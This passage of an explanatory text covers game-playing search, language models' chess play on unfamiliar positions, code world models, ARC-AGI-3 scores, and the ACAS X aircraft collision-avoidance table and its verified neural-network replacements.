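
where Q is the move's average result, n is its number of visits, N is the total number of visits to the position, and c is usually about 1.41. If the position has had 1,000 visits, a move with 100 of them gets a bonus of 0.37 and a move with 10 gets 1.17. Unlike AlphaZero's formula, this one doesn't multiply the bonus by a learned probability, so the search tries every legal move early.

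The method's weak point is that random games can overrate a losing move. Suppose a move wins against 19 of the opponent's 20 replies and loses to the other. Random play gives the move an average of (19 − 1)/20 = 0.9, although a competent opponent will choose the reply that beats it. The search lowers this average only after it has visited the position often enough to find that reply.

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, ran this kind of search on three less familiar games, including five-by-five chess. The search never lost to an opponent that moved at random. So the method carries over to games it wasn't prepared for, but random play is a very weak test.

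### Search algorithms written by a language model

Li, Schultz and colleagues set a higher one in September 2026, in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*. They had the language model Gemini 3.5 Flash repeatedly rewrite the code that divides visits among moves and averages the results, and kept the versions that did best across 50 games. The model also wrote an evaluation function and a rule for ranking moves for each game, based on the game's rules.

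They then compared the resulting search with 15 established versions of Monte Carlo tree search, giving each program 50 milliseconds a move. In any given game, all the programs used the same evaluation, so the comparison tests only the search. The last column of the table compares the new search with a standard version of AlphaZero's formula.

| Test games | Number | Games in which the new search ranked higher |
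|---|---|---|
| Used during development | 50 | 65.2% |
| Existing games held back for testing | 19 | 62.2% |
| Newly generated games | 360 | 70.4% |
| Games with trained policy and value networks | 17 | 52.9% |

The advantage carried over to new games, but it nearly disappeared when both searches used trained networks. The percentages are averages over five runs of the whole process. Each run produced a different search formula, but their overall ratings were similar.

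Dedicated programs were far stronger and won nearly every game at medium and high settings. Against their easiest settings, the new search scored 32–41% in Othello, at most 10% in Go on a 9×9 board and at most 7% in chess. The search used an evaluation written for each game, so a program given only the rules would probably do worse.

Li and colleagues also compared search using a written evaluation of positions with search using a trained network. The version with the written evaluation won nearly all their head-to-head games, and only it scored any points against the dedicated programs. But the networks were small, and they played worse than the written rules even without search. In Stockfish, which has a well-trained network, the network did better than the written evaluation. The comparison shows that a written evaluation can beat a weak network, which matters most for a new game with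 no training data.

In Leduc poker, a small game with hidden information, the new search with written evaluation had an exploitability of 0.91. Adding a written function that guessed the opponent's cards from their actions made the result worse, raising exploitability to 1.21. Like unsafe subgame solving, such a function relies on the opponent behaving as expected, which a worst-case opponent won't do.

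### Chess positions near and far from the training data

A general-purpose language model can also choose moves directly, by reading a description of the position and writing a move. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested how much this depends on familiar positions. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the models trained on, so the researchers built three sets of 500 positions that should differ in how closely they resemble the training data:

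- *familiar* positions, each of which occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of master games
- *nearby* positions, which follow ten random moves by each side and don't appear in that database
- *unfamiliar* positions, with the kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares

They scored each move by how much it worsened the player's position according to Stockfish 17.1 at depth 30. In centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, the loss is

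min(max(0, score before − score after), 1,000).

An illegal move counts as 1,000. Some of the GPT-5 entries below follow from averages and percentage changes that Pleiss and colleagues report.

| Model and reasoning setting | Familiar | Nearby | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 51 | 493 | 846 |
| GPT-5, moderate | 12 | 72 | 299 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking off | 35 | 434 | 830 |

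Every model that Pleiss and colleagues tested did much worse as the positions became less familiar. Newer versions improved least in unfamiliar positions. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average loss fell by 70% in familiar positions, 11% in nearby ones and 6% in unfamiliar ones. Even when the researchers left out illegal moves, none of the GPT models without substantial reasoning beat random legal play in the unfamiliar positions.

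Part of the decline may reflect harder positions, since Leela's average loss, with two seconds a move, also ranged from 4 to 54 centipawns across the sets. Pleiss and colleagues therefore rely more on illegal moves, because the rules of chess are the same in every position. Gemini's rate of illegal moves rose from 0.2% in familiar positions to 51.6% in unfamiliar ones, and Claude's rose from 2.2% to 72.0%. By contrast, the searchless chess transformer from the earlier tests still played legally on 90% of its strangest boards.

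Illegal moves are also an imperfect measure. Random placement can easily put a king in check, which leaves the player few legal moves. About half of Claude's illegal moves weren't valid chess notation, though the overall pattern remained when the researchers read the models' moves in a second notation.

At the moderate setting, reasoning cut GPT-5's loss by 77% in familiar positions, 85% in nearby ones and 65% in unfamiliar ones. The model wrote an average of about 3,400 tokens (words or parts of words) for a familiar position and 17,000 for an unfamiliar one. Pleiss and colleagues divide each reduction by the number of tokens used, which gives 22.5%, 7.2% and 3.8% per thousand tokens, and conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation.

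That conclusion depends on measuring the gain as a percentage. In absolute terms, a thousand tokens reduced the loss by about 12 centipawns in familiar positions, 36 in nearby ones and 32 in unfamiliar ones. Neither measure is clearly right, because the familiar positions left little room for improvement. The researchers also tested Claude and Gemini only at their lowest reasoning settings and collected all the GPT-5 answers in 2025, so the study can't show how well later models play when they reason at length.

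### Why the same question can get different answers

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and the program around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the model gives one chess move 60% and another 40%, two queries will produce different moves 48% of the time. A setting called *temperature*, T, controls the randomness by changing each probability p to

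p^(1/T),

and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. With T = 0.5, the 60% and 40% become 69% and 31%. As T approaches zero, the program always picks the most probable token.

Answers can still vary at that setting because of the floating-point rounding that Stockfish's network avoids. A provider often processes many users' queries together, so the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding, can depend on how busy the service is. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and all the text that follows may then differ. A provider may also replace the model without changing its name.

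When a model reasons for thousands of tokens before choosing a move, its reasoning can diverge at many points from one run to the next. Researchers therefore need to repeat queries, just as Atari researchers need several training runs, and to record the exact version of the model.

### Writing the rules as code

Language models know a great deal about games but often play illegal moves. Search plays only legal moves but needs exact rules, so Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model write them. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a description of a game and records of five playthroughs, and asked it to write the rules as a Python program. They call this program a *code world model*. It needs functions that list the legal moves, carry out a move, identify whose turn it is and return the final scores. *Distilling Game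 Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Monte Carlo tree search can use the program immediately if it is correct.

Lehrach and colleagues checked the program by comparing its output with every step of the recorded games. They sent any errors back to the language model to correct until the program passed every test or the model ran out of attempts. Monte Carlo tree search then used the finished program to choose moves, running 1,000 simulations for each one. The table gives results for games without hidden information, with 200 games against each opponent.

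| Game | Wins against Gemini 2.5 Pro | Of these, by forfeit | Wins and losses against search on the true rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Connect Four | 200 | 3 | 97 and 103 |
| Tic-tac-toe on a larger board | 182 | 0 | 125 and 75 |
| Chess variant | 200 | 189 | 67 and 60 |
| Backgammon | 200 | 200 | 15 and 185 |

Gemini forfeited when it chose an illegal move or took too long, and it didn't receive a list of legal moves. Its defeats in backgammon and the chess variant are therefore weak evidence about its strategy. Connect Four and the larger tic-tac-toe are better evidence, because search won almost all those games through play rather than by forfeit. In the larger tic-tac-toe, search with the code world model also beat search with the true rules, probably because only the code world model had an evaluation function.

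In backgammon, the program predicted 99.93% of test moves correctly, yet search using it lost 185 of 200 games against a player using the true rules. Lehrach and colleagues describe the two players as similarly good in all the games, which conflicts with their own figures. A rare but important error in the program's rules could explain the losses, though the accuracy figure alone can't confirm this.

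For games with hidden information, the language model also wrote a function that guesses what a player can't see. This approach failed on gin rummy, which has complicated scoring. The program passed only 78% of its tests on the rules. Search using this program forfeited 94% of its games against search using the true rules, because errors in the inferred rules led it to choose illegal moves or crash. Against a random player, it forfeited only 4% of games when it went first and 13% when it went second, which suggests that stronger play led to more situations where the program was wrong.

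### A missing rule that the tests don't catch

Aguilar Martín tested whether a single missing rule could do this kind of damage. He added a rule to the five-by-five version of chess so that when a game reaches 100 half-moves, the player with more pieces wins instead of the game ending in a draw. The rule decides only 2.5% of random games but about half of games between competent players.

Suppose a player who is one piece behind is about to make the last half-move of the game. Capturing a piece would level the material and draw the game, and any other move loses. A program without the extra rule scores every move as a draw. More search doesn't help, because the error is in how the program scores the end of the game. The program may choose a losing move while reporting that a draw is certain.

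In Aguilar Martín's main experiment, two players searched with the same number of simulations, but one used the old rules. That player scored 40.4% over 2,400 games, counting draws as half, compared with 49.5% when both players had the true rules. The old and true rules differed in less than 1% of the positions the search visited, so the mistake would barely have shown up in a test of overall accuracy.

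A test on random games misses a rule altogether if the rule never comes up. For N games and a rule that decides a fraction r of them, the probability is

(1 − r)^N.

With r = 0.0253 and 40 games, this probability is about 36%. With 200 games, it falls to 0.6%. The expected damage is this probability multiplied by how much the missing rule worsens play.

Aguilar Martín also had a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, write the program from a description that omitted the extra rule. Nine of the 20 programs passed their tests, but those nine averaged only 34.5% against search on the true rules. When the description included the rule, all 20 programs passed and averaged 47.1%. The model didn't reliably infer the rule from examples of it in action. These results come from one author and one family of language models, but they suggest that such models are better at translating stated rules into code than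 at inferring unstated ones.

Testing on games played by skilled players can expose such errors. Aguilar Martín built a small hidden-information game in which a faulty program passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games and then lost every real game. When he replaced one random game with one played by a competent player, the test found the fault. This method requires a trusted player with access to the true rules, and someone facing a new game may not have one. Search has the same weakness whenever it uses an estimated model, including one of the physical world.

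### ARC-AGI-3: discovering the rules

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, gives the player no description of its games. Each game appears as a 64×64 grid of coloured cells, and the player presses one of a few keys or selects a cell. The player has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning, then complete a series of increasingly difficult levels. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each one completed all its levels.

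The score depends on efficiency. For each completed level it is

min(1.15, h / a)²,

where h is a typical number of actions for people who completed the level and a is the number the program used. A program that needs twice as many actions gets 25%. Later levels count more, so the first of five levels contributes only a fifteenth of a game's score. A program that completed only the first level of every such game, at human speed, would score 6.7%.

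At release, the best language model scored far less than that. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. The paper also argues that such models' reasoning depends on what they already know, because they can automate only fields that their knowledge covers and that give exact feedback on answers.

The scores depended partly on the *harness*, the software that passes the screen to the model and controls what it can remember. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had designed around a few of the public games. In another game, it scored 0% both ways, so the benefit didn't carry over reliably between games. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a more general change. OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier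 reasoning between turns and used *compaction*, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue it.

In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 than the models tested at its release. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results on two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries nothing forward except any notes the model writes. The other preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses OpenAI's compaction.

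| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, were both records when ARC Prize published them. With OpenAI's context management, Astra did well even at the lowest reasoning setting. Its difficulties on the standard harness therefore probably came more from trouble keeping track of what it had learned than from an inability to work out the rules.

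Comparisons between models have to use the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

With OpenAI's context management and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. In a separate test where it could run code, it modeled the games in code and wrote search programs to plan with those models. For a maze game with moving guards, it added combat and patrols to its model as it encountered them, and wrote a tool to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. This resembles a code world model, except that the agent can correct the rules while it plays. Unlike a search over a game's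 legal moves, an agent that can run code can also act outside those moves.

### What a high average leaves untested

Not all learned systems fail when a game is new. Astra's scores show that failures on unfamiliar rules can depend on the model and on how much it can remember. These scores are compatible with the chess study, which found large failures in older models, mostly tested with little or no reasoning.

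It is less clear how unfamiliar the games were to Astra. The test games are private and differ from the public ones, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers. However, a company could train a model on many similar games, which *ARC-AGI-3* describes as a form of overfitting, and a high score alone can't rule this out. ARC Prize regards Astra as real progress towards generalisation, but notes that the benchmark's games have fixed mechanics and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

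An average also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. The private set used for these scores has 55 games. A program could score about 63% by solving 35 of them perfectly and failing completely at the other 20, or by doing moderately well in all of them. Anyone relying on the program would need to know which. Even a program that averages close to 100% may be slow on some levels, because it gets extra credit on levels where it is faster than people.

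Finishing a level doesn't prove that the agent has understood all of the level's rules, either. It may be wrong about a rule that never mattered on its route, like the player who doesn't know what happens after 100 half-moves. Because the mechanics are deterministic, nothing in these games adapts to exploit the agent's habits, as an adversarial policy would.

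## Aircraft collision avoidance: a computed table and the network that replaces it

Games have exact rules, even if a player has to discover them, but engineers can only estimate how two aircraft and their pilots will move over the next half minute. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on such estimates when they designed the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) to succeed TCAS, the system that large passenger and cargo aircraft have to carry.

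MGHPCC's *ACAS X* lists versions for airliners (ACAS Xa), large drones (ACAS Xu), small drones and helicopters. ACAS Xa tells pilots to climb or descend, while ACAS Xu can also advise turns. Researchers have trained neural networks to imitate the computed table used to choose those turns, so the networks can be compared directly with the table.

### A table computed backwards from the collision

TCAS follows handwritten rules. It extends the aircraft's current paths in straight lines and assumes that a pilot will respond to an alert after five seconds. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes a different approach for ACAS X. It uses a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state, and a penalty for each outcome. The probabilities represent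 the aircraft's motion and the pilot's response. The penalty is large for a near mid-air collision and small for an alert, with extra penalties for reversing or strengthening earlier advice.

*Dynamic programming* then works backwards from the moment of a possible collision, much like retrograde analysis in checkers, but averages over chance events. The cost of a state s is

V(s) = the minimum over actions a of [c(a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)],

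where c(a) is the immediate cost of action a, P is the probability of moving to state s′, and the sum covers all possible next states.

Suppose an aircraft will pass an intruder in two steps. The penalty is 1,000 if the aircraft ends at the same height as the intruder, plus 50 for each step with an alert. Without an alert, the aircraft keeps its height relative to the intruder 60% of the time, drifts up one level 20% of the time, and drifts down one level 20% of the time. With an alert, it moves one level in the advised direction 90% of the time. Otherwise, it moves as if there had been no alert.

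| Steps left | Height difference | Cost without an alert | Cost with an alert | Table entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.6 × 1,000 = 600 | 50 + 0.1 × 600 = 110 | alert, 110 |
| 1 | one level | 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 | 50 + 0.1 × 200 = 70 | alert, 70 |
| 2 | none | 0.6 × 110 + 0.4 × 70 = 94 | 50 + 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 94 = 122.4 | wait, 94 |

The last entry follows from the first two. Waiting has a lower penalty with two steps left because an alert one step later will usually still be in time. Kochenderfer and colleagues found a similar delay in the optimised logic when the two aircraft are at nearly the same height. The full vertical table can need 10 million states, but a desktop computer can calculate it in about ten minutes. In flight, the system estimates the current state from its sensors once a second and looks up the advice in the table.

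The table's reliability depends on the accuracy of its model. If pilots in the example actually follow half of the alerts, the cost is 270 for waiting and 260 for alerting at once. The table still lists waiting as the better choice, with a cost of 94. More computation won't correct this mistake, as with the missing rule in five-by-five chess. Most of the increase from 94 to 270 comes from the pilots' behaviour, since a table built on the right model could only reduce the cost to 260.

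The grid is another approximation. Corteguera (2020) notes that dividing continuous quantities into steps, and separating horizontal from vertical variables, can hurt performance and make the system harder to extend to new environments.

### Compressing the table into a network

ACAS Xu's table for turns has seven variables: the distance to the intruder, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The original calculation produced hundreds of gigabytes of scores. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, started from a version 180 times smaller, with 120 million states and five scores for each. That version still took up more than 2 GB, and it had to be below about 120 MB to fit on older aircraft computers. Certifying new hardware would have been slow and expensive.

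Julian and colleagues' neural network needed only 2.4 MB. In many states, the two best actions have similar scores, so a small error can change the advice. They therefore penalised errors more heavily when those errors lowered the best action's score or raised another action's score. With this change, the network reproduced 90–94% of the table's turning advice, depending on the turn, up from 72–74%. Across all states, its advice differed from the table's 2.02% of the time.

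Departures from the table aren't always harmful. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network had 1.27 near mid-air collisions per 10,000, compared with 1.55 for the table. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the network's smoother advice between grid points, where the table uses the nearest entry.

A single network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an answer, so 45 smaller networks replaced it. The first set had 1.85 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for an updated table. Improved training reduced the networks' rate to 1.45. Over 10 million encounters, the networks had 1,451 near-collisions and the table had 1,472, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The final networks also reversed their advice slightly more often than the table did.

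### Proving a property for every input in a region

Simulation tests only a sample of situations. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced a solver that can check a whole region of inputs, and they tried it on an early set of 45 ACAS Xu networks. They checked, among other properties, that a network never advises "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed, when an intruder is directly ahead within specified limits.

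The solver searches for an input that violates the property. If it proves that none exists, the property holds throughout the region. Suppose a tiny network receives only the distance d and has one internal unit, h = max(0, d − 1). It gives "clear of conflict" a score of 3 − 4h and a turn a score of 1, then chooses the action with the lower score. It can choose "clear of conflict" only if h is at least 0.5.

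If the distance d is between 0 and 1, h is 0. If d is above 1 and at most 1.4, h equals d − 1, which is at most 0.4. Neither case allows a violation, so the network advises a turn at every distance from 0 to 1.4, including distances that nobody has tested. If the range extended to 1.6, the solver could return 1.55 as a counterexample.

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 such units, so trying both cases for every unit could require checking 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex avoids most of them. It treats the rest of the network as linear equations, temporarily lets units break their rule, and repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases only if a unit keeps needing repair. It also narrows the range of values each unit can take, and splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough for this narrowing to settle the rest.

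| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the cost of "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | held in 41, unfinished in 4 |
| 2. Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | held in 1, failed in 35 |
| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 for each | held in all |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | unfinished |
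| 8. Large vertical separation after weak left: only weak left or "clear of conflict" | 1 | failed |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in particular regions | 1 for each | held |

Katz and colleagues judged the 35 failures of property 2 acceptable because the networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice, which made the property too strict. The counterexample to property 8 was more serious because the network's advice there was inconsistent with the table's. They had already seen the same discrepancy in simulations and planned to retrain the network.

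The proofs for property 1 took about 110 hours in total. The solver used floating-point arithmetic, with checks to limit rounding errors, so Katz and colleagues don't claim that its results are completely guaranteed.

### Later checks of the networks and the table

These networks are now a standard test for verification software. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes 186 checks of the original ten properties, each limited to 116 seconds. Some of the original checks took days or never finished. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) instead calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that a network violates property 2. That probability depends on how common each input is assumed to be, so it could change in different airspace.

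*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) tests five of the 45 networks more directly, by comparing them with the table. The networks matched the table 92–99% of the time where it advised no action, but only 57–70% of the time where it advised a turn. A high overall accuracy can therefore hide frequent disagreement in the states that matter most. Some of the disagreement may come from different versions of the table, however, because the tables in this study have about 450 million states in total, far more than the 120 million that Julian and colleagues described.

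Boniol and colleagues also tested the ten properties on the tables. Property 8 held, which supports the view that the network's failure was an imitation error. Property 5, which requires a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left, failed in two of the five tables. Katz and colleagues had proved it for only one network, so the two results don't contradict each other. The failures show that a reasonable-sounding safety property can be false of the tables the networks are supposed to imitate.

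The same study weakens the original case for using networks. Boniol and colleagues stored the exact advice from each table in less than 3 MB by using binary decision diagrams, the method Böck used for Connect Four. Their program was also faster than the networks on average on a desktop computer. But it doesn't store the scores, so it can't yet combine advice about several intruders.

All these checks examine one piece of advice at a time, but in a real encounter each piece of advice changes the aircraft's position and therefore the system's next advice. To verify a whole encounter, researchers start with a range of possible positions, calculate every position that could follow, and repeat until the aircraft have passed each other. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) credits Julian and Kochenderfer with a 2019 proof of this kind for HCAS and VCAS,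 simplified open versions of the horizontal and vertical systems.

They also cite a 2023 comparison by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, which concluded that no existing tool could both settle every case and handle large problems. According to Christensen and colleagues, formal methods had still proved only selected properties by 2026. A proof about a whole encounter also depends on assumptions about how the aircraft move and the pilots respond, and may not apply if those assumptions are wrong.

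### When the model is wrong about pilots or aircraft

A network can err by departing from the table or by copying advice that is wrong because the table's model is inaccurate. Comparing the network with the table detects only the first kind of error. If the table alerts too late because real pilots respond more slowly than assumed in the model, a network that copies it perfectly will also alert too late and still pass the comparison.

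The 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, shows how a wrong assumption about pilots can contribute to an accident. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, while the second followed TCAS. The system didn't reverse its advice to the second crew, and the aircraft collided. Engineers later modified TCAS to handle this situation.

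Computed advice can have the same weakness. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn that a system optimised for pilots who always respond the same way can become less safe when they don't. In a simplified example from Kochenderfer and colleagues, every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond, so the best policy never alerts in the last five seconds before a collision, even though a faster pilot could still use an alert then. The ACAS X model instead assigns probabilities to many different delays.

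Simulations can expose a wrong model if their encounters come from another source. Kochenderfer and colleagues replayed radar recordings of more than 100,000 encounters in which TCAS had issued alerts, and also used separate models of US airspace and airport procedures. With ACAS X, the risk of a near mid-air collision was 4.8% of the risk without any system, compared with 9.0% for TCAS. That is a reduction of about 46%. (The article gives both 47% and 54%, and the second figure appears to be the remaining risk.)

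ACAS X also issued fewer unnecessary alerts than TCAS in most situations. When aircraft were deliberately flying 500 feet apart vertically, it issued 18,598 alerts, compared with 42,079 for TCAS. But it issued more alerts than TCAS on approaches to parallel runways, 10,363 compared with 7,580. Kochenderfer and colleagues attribute the increase to the model used to compute the table, because that model did not explicitly include such approaches. Comparing a network with that table could not have revealed the problem.

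Flight tests provide less evidence about rare failures. The FAA planned one for 2013 that would include conflicts, normal procedures and deliberate mistakes by pilots. Julian and colleagues mention a successful flight test of ACAS Xu on NASA's Ikhana drone in 2014, but report no measurements from it. Such tests can show whether the sensors, software and crew work together, but they include too few encounters to measure a near-collision rate as low as the one in the simulations, which was about one per 6,800 encounters.

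### Falling back to the table

One safeguard, which Christensen and colleagues call a *safety net*, combines the network with a store of the table entries it gets wrong. They compared their networks with the tables at every grid point and stored the tables' advice wherever the two differed. In flight, the program would check the stored entries first and use the network only if it found no match.

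| System | Networks | Grid points per network | Points the networks got right | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 40 | 53,792 | 99.65% | 4.8 MiB |
| VCAS | 9 | 4,053,465 | 97.77% | 222.8 MiB |

The combination agrees with the table at every grid point, however poor the network is, though a worse network needs more stored entries. Between grid points, the program uses the nearest one, so its advice there depends on how closely the grid represents the actual encounter. An earlier safety net by Damour and colleagues guaranteed agreement across continuous regions, but only for fixed speeds and with no time left before vertical separation was lost.

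HCAS also assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second (about 120 knots), whereas the official standards cover speeds up to 600 knots. A full version would need much more memory, with roughly 1.2 billion states in each part of the table. A safety net that restores the table's advice also restores any mistakes that come from the table's model.

### Unfamiliar inputs and handover to the pilot

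Unfamiliar positions within the grid are less of a problem here than in chess, because the networks train on every entry in the table. A program can also detect some unfamiliar inputs by checking whether they fall outside the grid. HCAS covers distances up to 56,000 feet, while the standard for ACAS Xu requires surveillance of head-on intruders out to about 85,000 feet. A range check could stop the program from treating an intruder 70,000 feet away as though it were 56,000 feet away.

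A range check would probably not flag an approach to parallel runways, because the distances, angles and speeds can all be within the usual limits and the pilots' intention to stay on separate paths isn't among the inputs. A more elaborate detector that used only those inputs would have the same problem. Designers would also have to decide what the system should do after a detection, since switching off the advice after a false alarm would remove protection from a crew that might need it.

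In the procedure that Christensen and colleagues assume, the pilot must judge whether the advice is safe before following it. The pilot can then reject a bad instruction, but may also reject a good one, as happened at Überlingen. Judging the advice also takes time, and a pilot who needs five seconds to respond can't use a warning that arrives three seconds before a collision.

Kochenderfer and colleagues report that in some situations more than 80% of TCAS alerts occurred during normal procedures with no risk of collision. Pilots who learn that most alerts are unnecessary may hesitate when one is real.
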